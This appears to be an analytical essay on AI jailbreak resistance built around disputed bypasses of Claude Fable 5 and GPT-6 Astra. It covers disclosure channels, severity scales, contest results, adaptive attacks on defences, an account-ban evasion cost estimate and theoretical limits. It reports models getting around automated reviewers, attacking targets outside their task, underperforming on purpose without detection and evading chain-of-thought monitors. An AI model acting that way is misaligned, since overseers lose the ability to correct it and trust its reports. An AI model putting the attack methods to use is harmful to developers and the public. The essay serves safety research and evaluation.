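Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak that outsiders could find within a month. Suppose also that the chance of someone reporting a narrow bypass in the first week is 95% if the model has such a jailbreak and 85% if it doesn't. If someone does report one, the officials should raise their estimate only to about 22%.

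Fable 5's classifiers blocked a wide range of probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which made a narrow bypass especially likely. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique unlocked only one behaviour within that margin.

A better test would apply the same technique, unchanged, to many cyber tasks, including some that only Fable 5 can do. Anthropic's comparison with other models covers the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It is good evidence that the answers about those vulnerabilities were of little use to an attacker, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do with harder flaws.

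A narrow bypass can also lead to a broader one. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, for example, took about two days to extend their single-question jailbreak of Fable 5 to parts of longer tasks. A company has good reason to investigate a narrow bypass quickly, even one that may turn out to be minor.

### What the repair cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the specific technique that Amazon had described, and it does so in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic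 "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't calculate how many honest users it affects for each attack it stops. Anthropic said the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work. If so, the repair did little to improve security directly and made the model less useful to programmers, and its main benefit may have been to satisfy the government.

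The suspension itself probably hurt users more. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people," according to The Next Web. The company argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. This is plausible, since every leading model has some narrow bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access itself.

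### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Another disputed jailbreak appeared in the same week. Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 using several AI agents. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also released the alleged system prompt for Fable 5, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

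Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous content. The system prompt is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat revealing them as a security risk.

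Screenshots are weak evidence of a universal jailbreak because they don't show how many requests failed, and a reader without expertise can't judge whether the answers would help anyone cause harm. The security writer Bruce Schneier repeated Pliny's claim as fact in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) but added no evidence. On 30 June, Anthropic said all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 so far were minor. No independent tester appears to have confirmed Pliny's claim or shown that the method worked across a whole domain.

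Anthropic did concede to SecurityWeek that Pliny's approach coaxed Fable 5 into continuing after it had refused, and that nearly all large language models have this weakness. It said its strongest protection comes from classifiers that run separately from the model. Anthropic therefore did not rely on the model's own refusals to stop the most dangerous requests, which fits the persistent lag view better than the convergence view.

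### Getting a report to the right people

A company can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that many outsiders have no safe way to report one. Both have a stake in the subject, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

Researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete reporting routes. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies use bounty programmes that require an application and a non-disclosure agreement, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the others. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks, which anyone can use without such an agreement. They can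 tell other affected companies, and can publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. This channel pays no bounty and doesn't cover biology.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes for reporting security flaws. Google instead relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a bad answer but not explain how they got it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

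### From a report to a fix

Once a report arrives, the company has to reproduce the jailbreak and find out how much it unlocks. It can then retrain the model or, more simply, update the classifier with examples of the attack or new rules.

The company should then run regression tests, which repeat old attacks on each new version to check that earlier fixes still work. It should also repeat a set of harmless requests to check that the new version doesn't block too many of them. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without any changes, and that low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Repeating that jailbreak before release would have revealed the problem.

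Stored conversations help a company find out whether anyone has already used a jailbreak. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had promised it would keep nothing. It says some misuse becomes visible only across several requests. The policy reduces those customers' privacy, and it helps only if the company learns of the jailbreak in time. If a report arrives 40 days after the first attack, the earliest conversations may be gone. A search can also miss misuse that looks like ordinary work.

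For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and has offered to share its new safeguards with the government for independent testing.

Companies rarely publish how long a fix takes. In the Fable 5 case, 19 days passed between Amazon's call to officials and Anthropic's announcement of the new classifier. That period included negotiations with the government, and Amazon may have told Anthropic earlier, so the technical work may have taken more or less than 19 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long fixes take for each model.

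This figure matters because a slow response can undo much of the benefit of making jailbreaks hard to find. Suppose that an attacker starts a new search whenever the company blocks the last jailbreak. If each search takes S days and the company takes F days to notice and block each new jailbreak, the attacker has a working one for this share of the time:

F / (F + S)

If an attacker takes one day to find each jailbreak and the company takes 19 days to fix it, the attacker has a working jailbreak 95% of the time. Cutting the fix time to one day would reduce this to 50%, as would increasing the search time to 19 days. In practice, a fix may take much longer when the attacker keeps the jailbreak private, because the company has to notice the misuse without a report.

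### Do fixes stop variants?

A fix may stop only the reported attack, or it may stop similar ones too. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gave no figure for variants. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree and say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples.

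Developers may be able to block whole classes of some attacks, but the expert tests give little reason to expect this for the techniques experts use. Trajectory Labs adapted an older technique to Fable 5's classifiers, and the UK institute kept jailbreaking GPT-5.6 after each round of repairs.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 was harder to resolve because the government and Anthropic had no shared way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is developing a scale for this, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

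| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

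Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could therefore give an expert hacker valuable help but be very awkward to use.

Adding up the four scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are.

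Anthropic illustrates that last rule with a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious at that time, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer would rate CJS-0.

On this scale, even a universal jailbreak can rate CJS-0 if the model is too weak to offer attackers anything new. That is reasonable for deciding which problem to fix first, but it makes the scale a poor measure of resistance. A jailbreak's rating can fall because other models have caught up, even if no one has improved the safeguards, and it can rise overnight if someone posts a secret technique online.

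If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain. Anthropic proposed these criteria while defending itself against the government, so it had an interest in a scale that would make the bypass look minor. Amazon's involvement is somewhat reassuring, since Amazon had reported the bypass.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system resembles CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws, and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three of Anthropic's. 0DIN already used a CVSS-like scale to sort the hundreds of reports its bounty programme receives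 each month.

A shared scale would make reports easier to compare, but companies would still be grading their own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer has reason to play down a jailbreak, because admitting to a serious one hurts its reputation. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

There is much less public evidence about real attackers than about testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack planning. They also mention Russian cybercriminals who used jailbreaks in their operations.

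In the Boko Haram case, members reportedly learned jailbreaking from the group, so they didn't each have to discover a technique. Most measures of resistance, such as expert effort and bounty results, reflect how hard it is to find a new jailbreak. For people who learn an existing one, it matters more how quickly companies block known techniques and whether a weaker model is available.

The group also reportedly wanted help with conventional weapons and planning, but companies have put their strongest safeguards around biological weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. A model could therefore do very well in the most demanding tests and still be useful to such a group. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say which models either group used or how much the answers helped, so these cases don't show that anyone defeated the best current safeguards.

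## Are models harder to jailbreak because they are better aligned?

Newer models are usually more capable than older ones, behave better in ordinary use and have stronger safeguards. Any of these changes could make them harder to jailbreak. Because the changes tend to happen together, comparing an old model with a new one doesn't show which change was responsible. Comparisons are more useful when they vary one factor and keep the others as constant as possible.

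| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Greater capability | Models of different ability with the same safety training |
| Better alignment | Models that behave differently when nobody is attacking them, with the same defences |
| Purpose-built defences | One model with and without a particular defence |

It is hard to test whether better-aligned models are harder to jailbreak, partly because of how developers measure alignment. Anthropic counts cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, along with deception and similar behaviour. If a jailbroken answer lowers a model's alignment score, better-aligned models will be harder to jailbreak by definition. A fair test of the convergence view needs measures of alignment that involve no attacker, such as whether a model cheats on a difficult task or lies about its work.

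### Do smarter models resist more?

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute collected much of the evidence on capability in a public contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for prizes worth $171,800. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. In one, an attacker tried to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Participants could attack through the chat or hide instructions in material the agent would read, and they didn't know which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

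The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. They compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The UK AI Security Institute gives the result as R² = 0.097, so differences in science scores account for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but Davies considers this trend far too small to explain a jump like the one from ten minutes to seven hours.

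Across all nineteen models, which is a small sample, the correlation is about 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.67. The data are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different resistance, and GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o without being correspondingly harder to attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a follow-up contest, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also highly capable. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more resistant,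 but a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models, so capability may help more than these results suggest.

Both contests are indirect evidence about universal jailbreaks, because they mainly tested whether agents would break rules or obey hidden instructions. In the first contest, hidden instructions worked 27.1% of the time and direct requests worked 5.7% of the time.

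### When the attacker is less capable than the target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, found a much stronger relationship. They used AI models as attackers, which let them measure the capability of both attacker and target. They undid the refusal training of 22 open-weight models by training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. These models then attacked a range of targets, in more than 500 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, using two methods that adapt to the target's replies.

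The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They defined the gap between an attacker with score a and a target with score t as

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The attack success rate (ASR) then roughly follows a straight line on the same scale:

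logit(ASR) = k·δ + b

Here k sets how quickly the success rate changes with the capability gap, and b sets the success rate when the two sides are equally capable. The median values across the targets were k = 1.5 and b = −0.7. The researchers used these values to forecast a human attacker's success against future models, assuming the human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The table applies their formula to four possible targets.

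| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate for the human |
|---|---|
| 80% | 62% |
| 89.8% | 33% |
| 95% | 14% |
| 99% | 1.3% |

On this forecast, human attackers will become much less effective once models are clearly smarter than they are. The forecast is the best quantitative evidence for the old expectation Davies describes, that models will understand a situation too well to be fooled.

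This prediction calls for caution because a multiple-choice score is a crude measure of a person's skill at finding jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people learn as they go and reuse tricks across requests, which their automated attackers did not do. Experts also get far more than 25 tries. In 2026, the UK institute's experts still often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, so the predicted decline had not yet reached the best human attackers.

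The study also couldn't hold safety training constant, because it used models as their developers had released them. If companies put more safety work into their more capable models, some of the apparent effect of capability comes from that work. Three early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training and left them out of the general trend. So even in the study that most strongly supports capability as the explanation, safety training could outweigh it.

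The attackers' average success rate also rose almost linearly with their own test scores. A person attacking with the help of an AI model as capable as the target could keep the capability gap near zero, where the formula predicts success on about a third of requests.

### How both results can hold

The two studies can both be right, partly because they covered different ranges of capability. Panfilov and colleagues' models ran from a Llama model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, while the contest included only leading models of its time. After they excluded the exceptions, capability explained about 80% of the variation in how vulnerable their targets were. If a second test covered only a sixth of that range, and both the effect of capability and the scatter from other causes stayed the same, capability would explain only about 10% of the variation, close to what the contest found.

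The studies also used different attackers. Many of the attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study were weaker than their targets, and success fell fastest where the target was stronger than the attacker. The contest used a large pool of people, and the later comparison used attacks that had already worked on at least one model. A smarter model may resist most clumsy attempts and still fall to an attack that a skilled person has refined.

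Greater capability probably protects models more against less skilled attackers than against experts. Measurements of universal jailbreaks rely mostly on expert attackers, so they can show little benefit from capability even if ordinary users find newer models much harder to jailbreak.

A more capable model can also be harder to protect. The UK institute gives the example of an attacker who communicates with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring system can't interpret.

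### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are unusually useful to compare because Anthropic built both on the same underlying model and gave Fable 5 more safeguards. Any difference in their resistance to jailbreaks can't come from the model's values or intelligence.

Anthropic tested how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 respond to sensitive or harmful requests without the default instructions it uses in its own chatbot. It tested Fable 5 with its classifiers running and Mythos 5 without its deployment safeguards.

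| Test | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 96.94% | 97.09% |
| Appropriate conduct in longer conversations about child safety | 88% | 89% |
| Appropriate conduct in longer conversations about self-harm | 58% | 54% |

These differences are all within the margin of error. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ greatly in cybersecurity, where Fable 5 has its strictest added safeguards. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials on flaws in the Firefox browser. On another exploit-writing test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged nearly every attempt. Neither test included attempts to get past the safeguards, so the results don't measure how many hours of expert work the safeguards add to a jailbreak.

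Anthropic rated Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as similarly well aligned, but its automated attacker succeeded more than ten times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. If alignment were the main source of resistance, the two success rates should have been much closer.

Fable 5 was also more capable than Opus 4.8, which could have contributed to its resistance. But the public bounty, which tested very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, also produced no universal jailbreak, so the added safeguards evidently work well on the less capable model too. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, which fits the UK institute's view that effort and resources mostly determine how strong safeguards are.

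Written instructions can also make a large difference. When Anthropic added its chatbot's default instructions, Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 96% of the self-harm conversations, up from 58% without them, although the model's values had not changed. However, such instructions work only if the model is inclined to follow them, so this safeguard, unlike a separate classifier, depends on the model's training.

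### What GPT-6 Astra resists without classifiers

The comparisons between Claude models show how much added safeguards can do, but not how much the model itself contributes. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra are more useful for judging the model's contribution, because the company ran them without the classifiers it uses in its products.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of attacks that got past refusal fell from 41% to 8.5%. This appears to be a large improvement in the model itself.

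The comparison favours Astra, though. OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacking models that it had told to get past GPT models, and it designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. It therefore expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly.

As an extreme example, suppose that an old model and a new one each refuse 90% of 1,000 attacks, and that their failures are statistically independent. If a company then tests both on only the 100 attacks that beat the old model, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%, though they are equally resistant. OpenAI's selection was much less severe, since Sol still refused most of the cyber requests, but it could account for some of the 32.5-point gap.

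Another problem is that a model can learn to recognise the style of the attacks in its training. To guard against this, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data. Astra still had high refusal rates, so it had probably learned something more general than the style of one attacker.

The multi-turn tests, in which Astra also did better than earlier models, are stronger evidence. Their attackers adapt to each answer, so the results don't depend on prompts that beat an older model. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training too, and says they were quite different from the ones it trained against. It calls the results promising evidence that the robustness generalises. But the attackers came from the company's own red teaming, so outsiders with unfamiliar methods might have more success.

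OpenAI credits these results to its robustness training, which is a purpose-built defence even though it changes the model itself. Greater resistance within the model therefore does not necessarily come from better alignment.

### Astra was also better aligned

OpenAI tested how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded their authority while carrying out tasks. The results are useful because the test doesn't measure whether someone can talk either model into giving harmful information.

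| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI created the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so the model couldn't have been trained on them. It designed the planted-target test after agents running a hacking evaluation broke into another organisation's systems. The tasks were especially difficult or impossible, so the 55.4% does not measure how often Sol would do this in normal use.

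Resistance and alignment therefore both improved from Sol to Astra, as the convergence view predicts, but Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this text than Sol did and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks.

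This weakens one of OpenAI's alignment results in particular. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI based those flags on the model's chain of thought. If Astra writes down less of what would incriminate it, flags could fall even if its behaviour stayed the same.

The results in the table depend on what the models did, so this problem affects them much less. But a model may also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI acknowledges this and doesn't treat a score of zero as proof that Astra would always respect its limits.

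### Shared training or alignment itself?

Alignment could make a model more resistant to jailbreaks by giving it a general reason not to help with harm, which would apply even to attacks it had never seen. But OpenAI's training could have improved alignment and jailbreak resistance separately. Its alignment training covers how to interpret the company's written principles, how to use common sense as an agent, and how to recognise and resist prompt injection. OpenAI also trains the model against an automated attacker. More work on all of this should raise scores for both alignment and jailbreak resistance, even if neither affects the other.

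An experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would train four versions of one model: one with alignment training only, one with training against attacks only, one with both, and one with neither. The alignment training would have to leave out jailbreaks and prompt injections. If the version with alignment training only resisted new attackers better than the version with neither, alignment would be contributing to the resistance. The published results can't separate the explanations because they compare two finished models that differ in both kinds of training and in capability.

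GPT-5.6 Sol is a counterexample to a close link between alignment and jailbreak resistance. It attacked the planted target in more than half of the tests, but FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for it. FAR.AI tested Sol with OpenAI's safeguards in place, so the result applies to the whole system, which can resist known jailbreaks well even when the model has serious alignment problems.

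### Training models to reason about safety rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment may fit both explanations. It teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. The UK institute lists it among the changes behind recent progress in safeguards, along with better monitoring and faster repairs.

In theory, reasoning should make models harder to jailbreak. Ordinary refusal training can fail when a harmful request arrives in an unfamiliar form, but a model that works out what the request would lead to, and which rule applies, could refuse it in any form. In support of this, Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning often made OpenAI's early reasoning models more resistant. In the 2025 contest, however, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more resistant, and longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini.

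Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, examined whether a model's written reasoning changes its decision to refuse or comply. They studied four open-weight reasoning models, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts for the main measurements. For each model, they trained a simple probe on its internal representation at the first token of its reasoning. The probes predicted eventual refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The first word alone predicted refusal poorly, so the information was in the model's internal state.

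They also stopped the reasoning partway and had the model finish its answer eight times from the same point. If q is the share of those answers that were refusals, they measured how undecided the model still was with

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all agree. Its average was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning. A split of about 95 to 5 gives a value of 0.2, so the outcome was nearly fixed by then.

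Turning reasoning on changed some decisions, but the usual outcome stayed the same for at least 70% of prompts. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three answered more of both, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, refused more of both. Ri and colleagues found a similar trade-off with existing methods for improving safety through reasoning, which mostly made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

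These findings count against the idea that models resist attacks by deliberating, but less against deliberative alignment as a training method. Training a model to reason about rules could change its immediate response, so that the right decision is already present when the visible reasoning starts. The four models were also small, and larger models may use their reasoning more effectively. Most of the experiments didn't involve an attacker adapting over many turns.

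### How much could alignment contribute?

The best evidence that alignment makes models harder to jailbreak comes from attacks that defences outside the model handle poorly, such as splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 was good at considering a conversation as a whole. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had built up. In tests about violent extremism, it also took earlier messages into account when the user tried to start afresh. This looks like an understanding of the likely harm, and no classifier was involved. However, the reviewers were Anthropic's own, and a simulated user is probably less inventive than an expert.

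Astra's gains against unfamiliar attackers fit this argument, as does an earlier result from Wallace and colleagues, who made a model more resistant to jailbreaks without training it on any. Together, this evidence makes it likely that broad training in good behaviour provides some protection, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

The strongest evidence against alignment as the main cause is the large gap in resistance that the UK institute found between biology and other harms within a single model. A model that refused because it cared about the consequences should not have differed so sharply between kinds of harm, unless it considered the others trivial. The difference in resistance between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, two similarly aligned models, is further evidence against alignment as the main cause, and is larger than any gain that researchers have traced to alignment alone.

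A model with good values can also be misled when it lacks the relevant facts. For example, a model that wants to prevent cyberattacks may help someone break into a company's network if it believes the company hired that person to test its security. Better judgement would make the model more suspicious of an implausible story, but it wouldn't help much against a plausible one.

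## Are there reasons to expect attackers to keep finding a way?

In December 2025, Davies, whose team had broken every system it tested, thought developers were still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers. One argument for expecting attackers to keep succeeding, however much safeguards improve, has three premises. A developer has to defend against every possible input, while an attacker needs only one that works. The attacker moves second, so can design an attack around the safeguards already in place. Attackers can also automate the search for weaknesses, which helps them because some attacks become more effective with longer prompts and more attempts.

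### The defender has to cover every input

No developer can test every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Safeguards therefore have to generalise from a tiny sample of attacks to all the others.

The best reply is that an attacker with a long project also needs many things to go right, because one suspicious request may be enough for the company to start looking into the account. A company can also block almost a whole subject, as Anthropic initially did with biology on Fable 5, so that the classifier only has to recognise the topic.

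This works well against attackers who need a new trick for each question, but less well against a universal jailbreak, because the attacker can use one discovery for the whole project.

### The attacker moves second

Research on image classifiers is the main precedent for what happens when attackers can respond to a defence. Attackers can fool these classifiers with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Changes too small for a person to notice might make a classifier label a cat as a lorry.

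Researchers have proposed defences for over a decade, and most failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. In 2017, two researchers evaded all ten detection methods they tested, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Attack programs usually calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. The seven defences made that calculation fail without making the classifier itself robust.

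Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, so knowing about the problem had not been enough to avoid it.

Some defences did last. Adversarial training has held up in later tests, though it makes models less accurate on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of alteration left out of the training. Other methods offer a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only changes so small that a person wouldn't notice even somewhat larger ones.

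*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports what was then the best result on a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The model labelled 73.71% of them correctly under attack, about 3 points above the previous record. More computing power and better data helped, but the researchers estimated that some errors would always remain. People also failed to recognise many of the altered images that the model got wrong, so part of the remaining gap came from a flaw in the test. Image models have therefore become more resistant to attack, but slowly.

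Language models are in some ways harder to defend. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, points out that a chatbot has no single well-defined task to secure. This makes it harder to agree on what counts as a failure.

But companies have advantages that the image tests usually left out. Attackers can't inspect a commercial model's internals, and the company can ban them. If attackers adapt to its safeguards, the company can change those safeguards in response.

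### Language-model defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The table gives five examples.

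| Kind of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Training against attacks | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Separate filter | Google's Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, so testing it with old attacks would have given almost no warning of its weaknesses.

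More than 500 people also took part in an online contest to break some of the defences. Collectively, they succeeded on every test in a selected set, while an automated attack succeeded on 69% of them. With images, simple programs had been far better than people at finding attacks.

Most of the twelve defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and several of the filters were small models, much weaker than the classifiers that protect leading commercial models. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to confidence scores that a company would normally hide. They wanted to know whether a defence could fail, rather than how much effort that would take. Their results are strong evidence that a low success rate against old attacks does little to show that a defence is secure, but they are not much help in estimating how long a layered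 commercial system would resist attack.

### Attackers can automate the search

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own carefully adjusted attack. That has become less true. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by UK AISI in February 2026, describes an automated technique that defeated the strongest deployed classifiers, including Anthropic's.

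The queries needed to defeat Anthropic's classifiers cost only about $330, but the institute took months to develop the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack was also very easy to notice, because it took about 660,000 queries and set off the classifier many times. The institute tested OpenAI's classifier with accounts that were exempt from bans. OpenAI would probably have closed an ordinary account.

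By a rough calculation, account bans could cost an attacker far more than the queries themselves. If a classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the company closed each account after 200 flags, the attacker would need 1,650 accounts. At $5 each, these would cost $8,250, or 25 times as much as the queries. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $100, the accounts would cost $165,000.

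UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone could stop this kind of attack. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. Anthropic and OpenAI have added protections against the technique. Anthropic had already been using more powerful classifiers offline to look for attempted jailbreaks.

Monitoring and bans are most useful while the attacker is still searching. A working jailbreak no longer sets off the classifier, so the attacker can use it from a new account. The company has to notice the search before it succeeds, or study the flagged traffic to learn what the attacker found.

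Companies can automate the search for jailbreaks too, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6, and fix what they find before attackers can use it. The forecast based on capability gaps suggests that smarter models may become harder for people to fool, but attackers can use smarter models to search for jailbreaks.

### What the theorems prove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it completely, some prompt can bring it out. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, which has a small weight α. Each sentence of a suitable prompt shifts the weight towards the badly behaved part. The number of sentences needed is at most

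(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here β measures how much a typical sentence distinguishes the two parts, and ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the badly behaved part.

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was between 5 and 20, and that α was between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. If β is 5 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives about five sentences for the larger α and seven for the smaller. So if training made the bad behaviour 160,000 times rarer, an attacker would need only two or three more sentences.

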